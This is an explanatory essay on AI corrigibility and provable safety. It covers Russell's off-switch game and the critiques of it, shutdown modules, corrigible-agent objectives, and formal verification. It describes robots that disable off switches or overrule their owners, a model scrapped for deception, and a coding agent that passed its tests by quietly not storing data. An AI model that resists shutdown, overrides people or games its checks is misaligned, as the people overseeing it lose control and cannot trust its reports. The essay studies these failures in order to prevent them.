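AssistanceZero works better because it separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. A neural network uses the game so far to predict which block belongs in each position, what the human will do next, and how many points are still to come, and it also suggests promising actions. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero uses these predictions to simulate different continuations and choose an action. The network learns to approximate Bayesian inference because nobody could apply Bayes' rule separately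 to 10^400 goals.

Training required far more games than people could play, so the researchers built a simulated human. They recorded five people over 18 games, trained a model to imitate them, and combined it with planning so that it built at about the speed of a real player. They then compared several assistants on houses that none of them had seen in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Building actions by the simulated human | Share built by the assistant |
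|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict human players | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. In one game it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

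Russell's theory predicts this kind of responsiveness, but Laidlaw and colleagues were measuring helpfulness. Their assistant could do nothing worse than spoil a house, and it had no off switch to disable.

### Language models that ask

Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how developers could train a language model this way. Each message in a conversation would be a move, and the goals would come from a large collection of task descriptions. One model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Developers now commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward a model for fooling the raters. A judge that knows the task would remove much of that incentive, unless the assistant could fool the judge too.

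*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to existing language models without further training. When a request is ambiguous, the paper's system, REVOIR, lists several things the user might mean and estimates how likely each is. It then simulates the possible answers to a clarifying question and estimates how much better it could act after receiving them. It asks the question only if the expected improvement is worth more than the user's time. This is the off-switch calculation with the human's time taken into account.

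The researchers tested REVOIR on simulated household tasks, such as making breakfast for someone who secretly prefers non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. In a separate test on ambiguous factual questions, some simulated users could correct a wrong answer afterwards. With those users, REVOIR relied more on corrections and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, which no other method in that comparison did. Ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification when they had more time to think.

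All the users in these tests were language models, not people. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead and can't yet mix questions freely with actions.

### New theorems

Other researchers have looked for games that a robot can solve exactly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of such games in which a single human action reveals the goal. Their example also shows how a robot that is trying to help can still be impossible to correct.

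A human and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. For shape A, the human's next block has to go at the side. For shape B, it can go at the side or on top. Suppose the robot assumes that the human acts as if alone, and so would choose between the two positions at random when building B. If the robot initially gives A a probability b, then after seeing a block at the side it gives A a probability of

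b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

When b is less than 1/3, the result is below 1/2, so the robot still guesses B and finishes that shape. A block on top would only reinforce this wrong guess, so a human who wants A has no move that will get it.

The robot can solve this problem by assuming that the human chooses blocks partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B could have shown that by placing the block on top, so placing it at the side implies that they want A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for games in this class, this reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies and is quick to compute, though assistance games in general remain intractable.

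*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, studies a human and an assistant who play many rounds and start without a shared way of communicating. In each round, the human sees what is wanted and acts, and the assistant responds after seeing only the human's action. The paper gives learning algorithms for both players that, over time, bring their average payoff to at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

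This is the first guarantee of its kind for algorithms that run in a reasonable time. However, the running time grows as a fixed power of the number of possible preferences, so the algorithm would be far too slow for the 10^400 houses in Minecraft. The guarantee also requires the human to follow the prescribed algorithm. The human's preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to anything the assistant does.

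## Where do the guarantees in Russell's approach stop?

The off-switch theorem is only as useful as its assumptions are realistic. Critics, including some of Russell's collaborators, have relaxed these assumptions one at a time and found that the robot often still defers, but in fewer cases than one would like.

### Owners who make mistakes

In the example of the box of old papers, acting at once is worth 7 and deferring to an owner who always chooses correctly is worth 9. Suppose instead that the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether throwing the box out would be good (a 90% chance, worth +10) or bad (a 10% chance, worth −20). Deferring is then worth

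0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e.

This is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 18%. If the robot believes its owner errs more often than that, it will throw the box out without asking, because it is trying to help.

The more confident the robot is that its action is good, the fewer mistakes it tolerates:

| Chance that the action is harmful | Error rate below which the robot defers | What it does above that rate |
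|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | Acts at once |
| 1% | 2% | Acts at once |
| 10% | 18% | Acts at once |
| 50% | 33% | Switches itself off |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied imperfect humans in their original paper. Their human allows an action worth U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means more mistakes. Mistakes are most common when U is close to 0 and little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

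Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C),

where π′ is the slope of π and C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The second term is what the robot would lose if people overruled it at random. The first is what it gains because the human's choices depend on U, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

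Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right not to defer to people. They describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. This is a fair point, but the robot uses its own estimate of how often people err to decide who counts as a toddler, and a machine much more capable than any adult might count all of us as toddlers.

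They also acknowledge that the robot in their model can learn about U only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources could disable the switch, go through the box itself, and then decide. If it can recognise treasured letters reliably, this is worth 9, which is more than 9 − 11e for any error rate e above zero. Arbital calls a closely related difficulty the "problem of fully updated deference". Once a machine has learned everything it expects to learn from people, its remaining uncertainty gives it no reason to let them stop it.

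### A robot with the wrong model

The theorem also assumes that the truth is among the possibilities the robot considers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programming error makes this assumption false.

In Carey's game, the robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a gamble worth either 2 or −50, depending on which of two equally likely sets of preferences the human has. The human knows which and advises the robot. But there is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, so that the robot calculates +54 where the true value is −50. A robot with this error takes the gamble whatever the human advises, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. In 5% of games, the robot has the error and the gamble is worth −50, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, so the average is negative however good the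 advice is.

A shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot treats the command as evidence about which of two sets of preferences the human has, and its formula favours the gamble under both, so the command doesn't change its choice. The robot is uncertain about human preferences, as Russell's second principle requires, but if the gamble is really worth −50, every possibility it considers is wrong.

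If the designers instead hard-code obedience to the command, the human can order the safe option and shut the robot down if it disobeys. This yields 1 in 90% of games and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. Hard-coding fails if the robot can bypass the point where the command applies, because a faulty robot will do so. Carey considers two repairs. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down, so the human gains nothing. The other repair, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's called utility indifference, compensates the robot for exactly what it loses by shutting down. The robot then keeps its off switch if removing it has a slight disadvantage, but removes it if there is a slight advantage, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts.

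Carey argues that designers cannot rely on giving the robot a prior broad enough to include the truth, because reasoning over every possible world and every possible set of values is intractable. Real designers will use shortcuts, and all of these would have to be free of relevant errors for the guarantees to hold. The theorems are therefore "no substitute for a working shutdown button", which is meant to work when other precautions have failed.

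Carey proposes a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately and that would override the rest of the system. Like the greenhouse wrapper, it would need a proof about only a few lines of code. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to remove or evade the module, even if the system's model of human preferences is badly wrong. Carey thinks such a system could be described within Russell's framework, but leaves the design to others.

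### Does the robot want to know?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their theorem to the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 result that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that Good's result assumes the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

Designers might instead want a machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcome, as many people do. Such a machine sometimes avoids information, because evidence can mislead it into a bad choice. Machines that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact numbers can also avoid information. Even a machine designed to follow Bayes' rule may be unable to do so reliably, since exact updating is NP-hard in general. If it gives any probability to updating wrongly, it should refuse free information in some situations.

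A designer can reply that the theorem only has to hold for the AIs people build. Neth's examples of other decision theories don't apply to a machine that maximises expected utility. The computational point is harder to avoid, because it applies to any machine that has to reason about a complicated world.

Neth's other argument grants all of Good's assumptions. In an example adapted from Russell, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right. But Rob might mishear her answer, or Alice might lie or deceive herself about what she likes. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

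Suppose ε is 2% and Rob can hear Alice's answer and then do as he likes. If she refuses, Rob works out that there is still a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. Booking it would be worth 45 on average if she would like it and −5 if she wouldn't, so Rob books it anyway. He is willing to learn Alice's opinion, but he overrules it. Neth concludes that wanting information and deferring to people are different, which the original model doesn't separate because its human is never wrong.

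The 1.2% figure depends on Alice being just as likely to refuse a hotel she would love as one she would barely enjoy. If her mistakes instead follow the formula of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues with β = 5, she errs about 6% of the time, mostly over small gains and losses. Asking is then worth about 40.2, and Rob still asks. So the theorem is less fragile than it appears from Neth's number, though a more confident Rob would again stop asking.

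The more serious problem is that Rob's behaviour now depends on his prior. Russell's approach was attractive because the machine would defer to people, which would keep them safe even if they couldn't write down the right objective. If their answers can mislead the machine, they need to give it a reasonable prior over their preferences, which may be as difficult as writing down the objective. Neth applies this to one of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A machine that is confident enough in the plan and doubtful enough of people's answers would carry it out without asking.

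### When the machine knows more

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-authored, drops this assumption but still assumes the human is perfectly rational.

Their main example concerns a user who wants to delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The assistant has obtained code for the job that is either legacy or modern, also with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these values:

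| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user learns nothing about the code from the request. A user with version 1.0 would refuse, since +3 and −5 average −1, and a user with version 2.0 would agree. The average result over the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The best strategy is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. A request then shows the user that the code is modern, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best possible assistant therefore acts without asking half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational.

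Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if the user knows everything it knows. In the opposite case, the assistant knows everything and never needs to ask. Between these two cases, giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, a user who sees only the first digit of the version number is asked every time, while a user who sees the whole number is asked only half the time. With the extra information, the pair can do best if the assistant runs one type of code without asking.

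Communication solves the original example. If the assistant can say "legacy" or "modern" when it asks, the user can make the right choice in all four cases, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the assistant can always defer. By the theorem, this works whenever the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. But a system that has read a million documents can't pass on everything it knows to a person who has to decide within hours. When the assistant can pass on only part of what it has observed, allowing it one more message can change its best strategy from always asking to almost never asking.

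These strategies are by definition the best for the user, but Garber and colleagues argue that people may still object to them because the payoffs in a model may leave out some of what people care about, including perhaps being asked. Garber and colleagues also assume that asking carries no penalty. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave had earlier found that the original result requires this assumption. In the example of the old papers, deferring gains 2, so the robot would stop asking if each interruption lowered its owner's payoff by more than that.

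### Telling preferences from mistakes

Under Russell's third principle, a machine learns about human preferences from human behaviour, but behaviour reflects mistakes as well as preferences. Someone who has kept a box of papers for ten years may treasure it, or may want to throw it out but keep putting it off.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that behaviour alone can't separate a person's preferences from the way they act on them. They represent a person as a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any R, some planner produces exactly this behaviour, for example one that ignores R and always acts as the person does. So even complete knowledge of what someone would do in every situation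 doesn't rule out any preferences.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour, as a scientist normally would, doesn't help us work out what they want. One simple explanation is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do, and another is that they are perfectly anti-rational and want the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that explanations like these are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be. A realistic account, with particular biases and wants, is probably more complicated.

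They concluded that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which observation cannot supply. The formula for π(U) contains one, the value of β. If the owner allows an action 88% of the time, U/β is about 2, and a robot that knows β can work out U. If it has the wrong β, it misjudges the strength of the preference. If it assumes a negative β, meaning that the owner tends to choose the worse option, it concludes that the owner dislikes the action.

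Every day, people work out what others want, because they share assumptions about which behaviour is a mistake and treat a remark such as "I wish I'd thrown those out" as evidence. Engineers can build similar assumptions into a machine. The proof shows that a guarantee about learned preferences depends on assumptions that nobody can check against behaviour alone, but it doesn't show that building them in is difficult.

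Some ambiguity about the human's goal remains even with the right planner. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that if every action that is best for one goal is also best for another, a robot that treats the human as acting alone can't become certain from such an action that the human has the first goal.

### More than one person, and people who change

The basic model has one human. Suppose instead that two people share a robot, and the robot is certain that a proposed action is worth +10 to Ann and −4 to Bob. If the robot maximises the total, it expects 6 from acting. If Bob holds the off switch and looks after his own interests, he will press it, so deferring to him is worth 0. The robot therefore prefers to bypass him. The off-switch theorem depends on the person at the switch wanting what the robot is trying to maximise, and when several people share a robot, there may be no such person.

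*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists this among the open problems. The questions include how a machine should treat the preferences of evil people and preferences for being better off than others, and how it should compare one person's gain with another's loss. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell nevertheless says that plural values are "far from impossible to handle", and gives the example of a machine that maximises the sum of everyone's utility. He adds that human survival is not a moral dilemma, and that machines could resolve most dilemmas wrongly without causing a catastrophe.

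That is a good reply to anyone who thinks philosophers must settle ethics before engineers can make AI safe, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. Großmann cites Peter Eckersley, who used impossibility theorems about collective choice to argue that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable requirement. Summing utilities satisfies some requirements but violates others. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process instead of with one set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible, but notes that someone then has to say which process is fair.

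Preferences also change, sometimes because of the machine. Großmann calls this "performative target shift" and suggests, for example, that widespread contact with AI systems might gradually make people more willing to let them act independently. Designers can remove the machine's incentive to manipulate people by having it serve the preferences people started with. But people also change their minds for good reasons. A robot that serves its owner's preferences from the day of purchase would keep protecting the old papers after the owner had decided to live with less clutter. The robot therefore needs a rule for telling legitimate changes from manipulation. Russell treats this as an open problem too.

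### Making obedience a separate goal

In all these cases, the robot defers only when it calculates that deferring serves people's preferences. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi instead proposes a corrigible agent, meaning one that accepts correction, with five separate objectives: deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact on its surroundings, and doing its task. Nayebi weights them in strict order, so that no amount of success at a lower objective makes up for failure at a higher one. If ignoring a shutdown order subtracts 100 points from the agent's score and the whole task can add at most 10, the agent scores higher by obeying, however sure it is that the human is mistaken.

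Nayebi proves that this agent accepts correction in Garber and colleagues' partially observable game. A further theorem covers many steps and agents that create other agents. It allows for errors in the agent's learned objectives and in its planning, and bounds the probability of a safety violation in terms of those errors. This avoids much of the trouble with priors, because obedience no longer depends on what the agent believes about human preferences. The agent still has to recognise an order, an off switch and a lie, and the bound is useful only if the agent makes few errors about these in the situations it actually meets.

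Nayebi also considers an attacker who can modify the agent. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever violate the requirements, because the attacker could make it run any program and disobey when the program stops. This is the same construction as HaltHarm, so it doesn't show that any particular agent is impossible to check. The question becomes decidable if it covers only a fixed number of steps, and Nayebi shows that a randomised algorithm can then certify safety in a reasonable time. The certificate doesn't cover later steps, so an agent could pass while preparing to do harm after the period ends, unless the requirements also prohibit the preparation.

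### From the game to a trained network

These theorems describe agents that choose actions by a stated rule. Neth observes that nothing in the transformer architecture obviously corresponds to such a rule. Garber and colleagues note that their results concern optimal play, and that algorithms that fail to find it may behave differently. A network trained on an assistance game could still learn only habits that work in training.

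Testing can't fully close this gap, partly because the proof by Armstrong and Mindermann applies to machines as well as people. A network that always waits for permission might be uncertain about what people want, or it might have a fixed goal of its own and wait because waiting earned a high score in training. These two kinds of network can behave identically in every test, then differ when they first have a chance to disable their off switches. Developers can also look inside a network, which gives them evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks, but researchers can't yet read a large model's objective from its parameters.

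### What Russell now thinks is impossible

In autumn 2026, The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reported Russell's views after OpenAI scrapped a model that had shown deceptive behaviour in tests. The headline seemed to show him giving up. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian account of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell said people imagine that the only solution is a machine perfectly aligned with them, which knows exactly what they want and helps them get it. He called that goal unattainable. He also said that he now regrets the term "value alignment", which he first used in 2014, and that it is a mistake to treat alignment as something developers do once before leaving a system to run by itself.

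This is much closer to Russell's 2019 position than the headline suggests. He already thought then that nobody could specify human preferences completely, which is why his second principle makes the machine uncertain about them. In 2026 he illustrated the danger of fixed objectives with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and found his food turned to gold. A machine can be useful and open to correction without knowing exactly what people want, and the off-switch theorem applies only if it doesn't know. At Oxford in February 2025, Russell expressed the hope that theorems of this kind might someday support provably beneficial AI, and InternetUA does not report that he has withdrawn it.

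Russell's emphasis has changed more than his theory. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he expected researchers to agree first on designs for provably beneficial AI, which would then give policymakers a concrete basis for regulation. He also expected economic incentives to favour strict standards, since one failure could damage a whole industry. By October 2026 he was calling for governments to certify AI models before release, as they do passenger aircraft, and criticising a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow development instead. Such certification would apply to whatever companies build, including systems that theorems about assistance games don't cover.

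## Can an AI be delivered with a proof that it is safe?

Turing's and Rice's theorems rule out a checker that correctly judges every program. A regulator could instead require developers to deliver each AI system with a proof that it is safe, and reject any system that lacks one. Checking a finished proof is easy, and a developer who can't find one would have to change the design and try again.

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that only a proof of safety can guarantee control of an artificial general intelligence. They write that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.

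### Code that carries its own proof

Their starting point is proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. The owner of a computer publishes a rule, for example that a program may read only from its own block of memory. A supplier then sends a program together with a proof that it follows the rule. The computer works out from the program's text what has to be true for the program to comply, and checks that the proof establishes exactly that. Suppose the program's block, called a, has ten cells numbered 0 to 9:

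```
for i from 0 to 9:
    total = total + a[i]
```

The proof has to show that i is between 0 and 9 whenever the second line runs, and this follows from the first line. If someone changes the 9 to a 10 before the program arrives, the program would try to read a cell outside the block. The proof no longer fits the program, so the computer refuses to run it. The owner doesn't have to trust the supplier or anyone who handled the program on the way.

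Tegmark and Omohundro want to build the same rule into hardware. AI chips would run only code that comes with a proof, and drones and DNA synthesis machines would operate only after checking one. In one of their scenarios, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus by drone. The machine at each step would stop unless it received a proof of safety.

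They expect the finished programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify easily. Networks would discover useful methods, and other AI tools would rewrite those methods as code with a proof. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an automated tool that examined a network trained to add numbers and wrote a Python program that does the same thing. The researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones the network never saw in training. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition has an exact definition and a short program, but nobody has found a short program that can hold a conversation, and there may not be one.

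### What the proof of seL4 covers

The best-known proof about a large piece of working software concerns seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which memory and devices. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its 8,700 lines of C code do what an abstract specification requires, whatever the other programs on the machine ask for. The work took about 20 person-years. They assumed that the hardware, the compiler and 600 lines of assembly code were correct, and later proofs removed the assumption about the compiler.

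In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw that lets one program learn another's secrets from small differences in processor timing. The seL4 proof doesn't cover timing, so Spectre didn't expose a mistake in any of its steps. The proof assumes an idealised processor, and real processors differ from it in a way that can leak secrets.

Still, the assumptions have held up quite well in practice. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which seL4 and other verified components running on real machines, including a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. The proof covers only the kernel, though. An AI running on seL4 can't write to memory it has no permission to use, but it can still give dangerous advice.

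### World model, specification and verifier

Proving anything about advice, or about plants in a greenhouse, requires a world model that describes what happens outside the computer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro, sets out a general scheme for this. In the paper, a "guaranteed safe" system comes with a world model, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The verifier may produce a proof that covers every case or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

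Suppose the greenhouse now has a heater, and a program that reads the temperature once an hour.

- **World model:** in one hour the temperature falls by at most 2 degrees. With the vent closed and the heater on, it doesn't fall.
- **Specification:** the temperature never goes below 5 degrees.
- **Controller:** whenever the reading is below 7 degrees, close the vent and turn on the heater for the next hour. Otherwise, let the AI do whatever it likes.

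The verifier's proof is short. Suppose the temperature is at least 5 at some reading. If it is 7 or more, it can't fall below 5 in the next hour. If it is between 5 and 7, the controller turns on the heater and the temperature doesn't fall. Either way it is still at least 5 at the next reading, so if it starts at 5 or above, it never falls below 5. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI makes its decisions, so it would hold for a superintelligence too. But it does assume that the temperature never drops more than 2 degrees in an hour. If a branch breaks a pane of glass and the temperature drops 6 degrees, the tomatoes may freeze.

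Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Level 0 has no model. Level 1 is a simulator that learned from data and that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model because the specification holds in every possible world. The earlier guarantee that the wrapper never sends a fifth command is roughly at level 5, if the computer works properly.

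Specifications have a similar ranking. The lowest are the intuitions of human judges and instructions in ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets. Handwritten rules for narrow properties, such as avoiding collisions, rank above these. Level 7, the highest, would encode everything people might want in every context.

No useful model of the world is certain to be right, so Dalrymple and colleagues propose including the uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps gives a probability of at least

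(1 − ε)^n

that the system meets its specification. The greenhouse program takes 8,760 hourly readings a year. If ε is 1 in 10,000, this guarantees only a 42% chance of a year without a violation. Raising that to 99% requires an ε of about 1 in 870,000, and the evidence for such a figure would have to come from experience with greenhouses. A proof can't supply it.

The figure also has to hold for the actions the system chooses. A capable AI searching for the best plan that its verifier will approve may favor plans that look good only because the model is inaccurate for them. A model could therefore be accurate for 99.99% of ordinary actions and wrong for most of the ones the AI selects.

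People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of things a person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This avoids having to predict what anyone will do, but if the set is too large, no useful system can be proved safe. A self-driving car can't be proved safe if pedestrians might do anything, because one might jump in front of it. If the set leaves out jumping, the proof doesn't cover pedestrians who jump.

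### Objections from biology, language and hardware

Dickson (2024) gives the most detailed criticism of these proposals in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, pointing out that proofs apply to symbols, while the threats are in the physical world. For example, engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool guaranteed that the software had no internal bugs of certain kinds, but not that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

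Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require accurate data about its initial state. Mapping one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that the proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

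In the comments under Dickson's post, one reader objects that the proponents' examples are much narrower. A synthesis machine that provably can't make *certain* pathogens only has to compare each order with a list, without simulating any bodies. That is feasible and useful, as the reader says. But the guarantee covers only the pathogens on the list, and the terrorists in Tegmark and Omohundro's scenario use AI to design a virus that isn't on it.

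Omohundro replied to Dickson in the LessWrong discussion of the post that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life, and that each branch of engineering has models that rest on it. Other participants doubted that this helps. Engineers rarely derive their models from fundamental physics and often fit them to measurements, and someone who knew only quantum field theory couldn't work out in detail how water freezes under pressure.

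Dalrymple and colleagues have a different answer to the claim that the world is too complex to model. Many of the worst scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which it could do only if the world were predictable enough. So if AI is that dangerous, they argue, sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But an AI planning an attack needs to model only what its plan depends on, while a safety guarantee has to cover every way the AI could cause harm.

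They also say that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that might be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is their best reply, though it supports modelling as good engineering more than it supports guarantees. By their figures, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory has since reduced the rate to under 0.4% per decade, although bridges still come without a proof that they will stand.

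Harm is also hard to define. Dickson cites misinformation, since an authentic photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "harm" is vague, and that whether a chatbot's advice will hurt somebody can depend on many facts about the world. Some of those facts may not exist yet. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve a protein interaction, which is harmless until a new pathogen emerges that relies on a similar interaction.

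Another participant in the LessWrong discussion distinguishes proving that a program is secure from proving that it is harmless. With enough work, an engineer could prove that a program withstands every attack from the internet, because the proof concerns only that program. Proving that it never harms anything else on the internet would require describing every other system it might reach, including bugs that nobody has found, since a seemingly innocent series of requests might crash a distant database. Omohundro's aim is closer to the first kind of proof. He wants to protect computers, cryptography and hardware from hostile AI, then use the protected hardware to limit how much computing power AIs can get. When another commenter pointed out that a hostile AI might build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden, he agreed that the problem was potentially huge.

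Dickson's last objection is that a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine they receive matches the one described in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a secret back door, and a person using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering, which would help, but someone would still have to inspect the factory.

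### How 2026 changed the balance

For decades, the most practical objection was that proofs took too much work. In 2024, replying to Dickson, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026. The experts were too cautious, as Claude's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared that November. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions came to more than 250,000 pages.

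The checks on this proof are good evidence for the plan to accept proofs from untrusted machines. Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four tests for AI-written proofs in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). They check whether the formal statement means what people think it means, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. The last is a real danger because Lean's official checker had contained such a bug. 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) describes how the community guarded against another one by exporting the proof as a 61.6-gigabyte file and running independently written checkers on it. One accepted the proof in under 28 minutes and another in just over three.

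AI has also made it much cheaper to verify software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs cover the compiled code, so they don't assume that the compiler is correct. They average nearly 1.5 million lines per library, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Security properties fall short of full correctness, so the comparison with seL4's 20 person-years isn't exact, but nobody would have paid people to write proofs on this scale.

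These results weaken Dickson's critique less than one might expect. He had granted that AI would help prove theorems, but argued that modelling and specification were harder. The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually favourable case because its formal statement was already in Lean's mathematical library, and number theorists had examined it repeatedly before Claude's proof appeared. There is no comparable formal statement of "this AI will not harm people" to prove.

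Even simple software shows the difference. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This is about as clean as a specification gets, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it, so the requirement that files get smaller has to be specified separately. Lorica also recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly no longer storing the data. The change passed the tests, and it would also have passed a proof checker if the specification hadn't mentioned storage.

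Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. Their employer sells verification, but the examples support their conclusion. AI can help with specifications too, by drafting them and looking for cases in which they go wrong, but people still have to judge whether a draft matches what they meant. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that translating ordinary mathematical language faithfully into Lean is harder in general than the halting problem, and give examples in which AI changed the meaning. Like the halting theorem, their result doesn't rule out any particular translation. But mathematicians write much more precisely than legislators do. If an AI drafts the specification for its own successor, people have another reason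 to read it carefully.

Cryptographers turned their intuitive notion of a secure code into a precise definition based on a test. An attacker picks two messages, receives one of them encrypted, and has to guess which it is. The code is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power does noticeably better than chance. RESI, a new institute whose founders include the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, hopes to find comparable definitions for the safety of superintelligence. It may well find some for particular properties, such as keeping a secret. Harm will be harder to define, because it depends on people's bodies and circumstances as well as on what a computer does.

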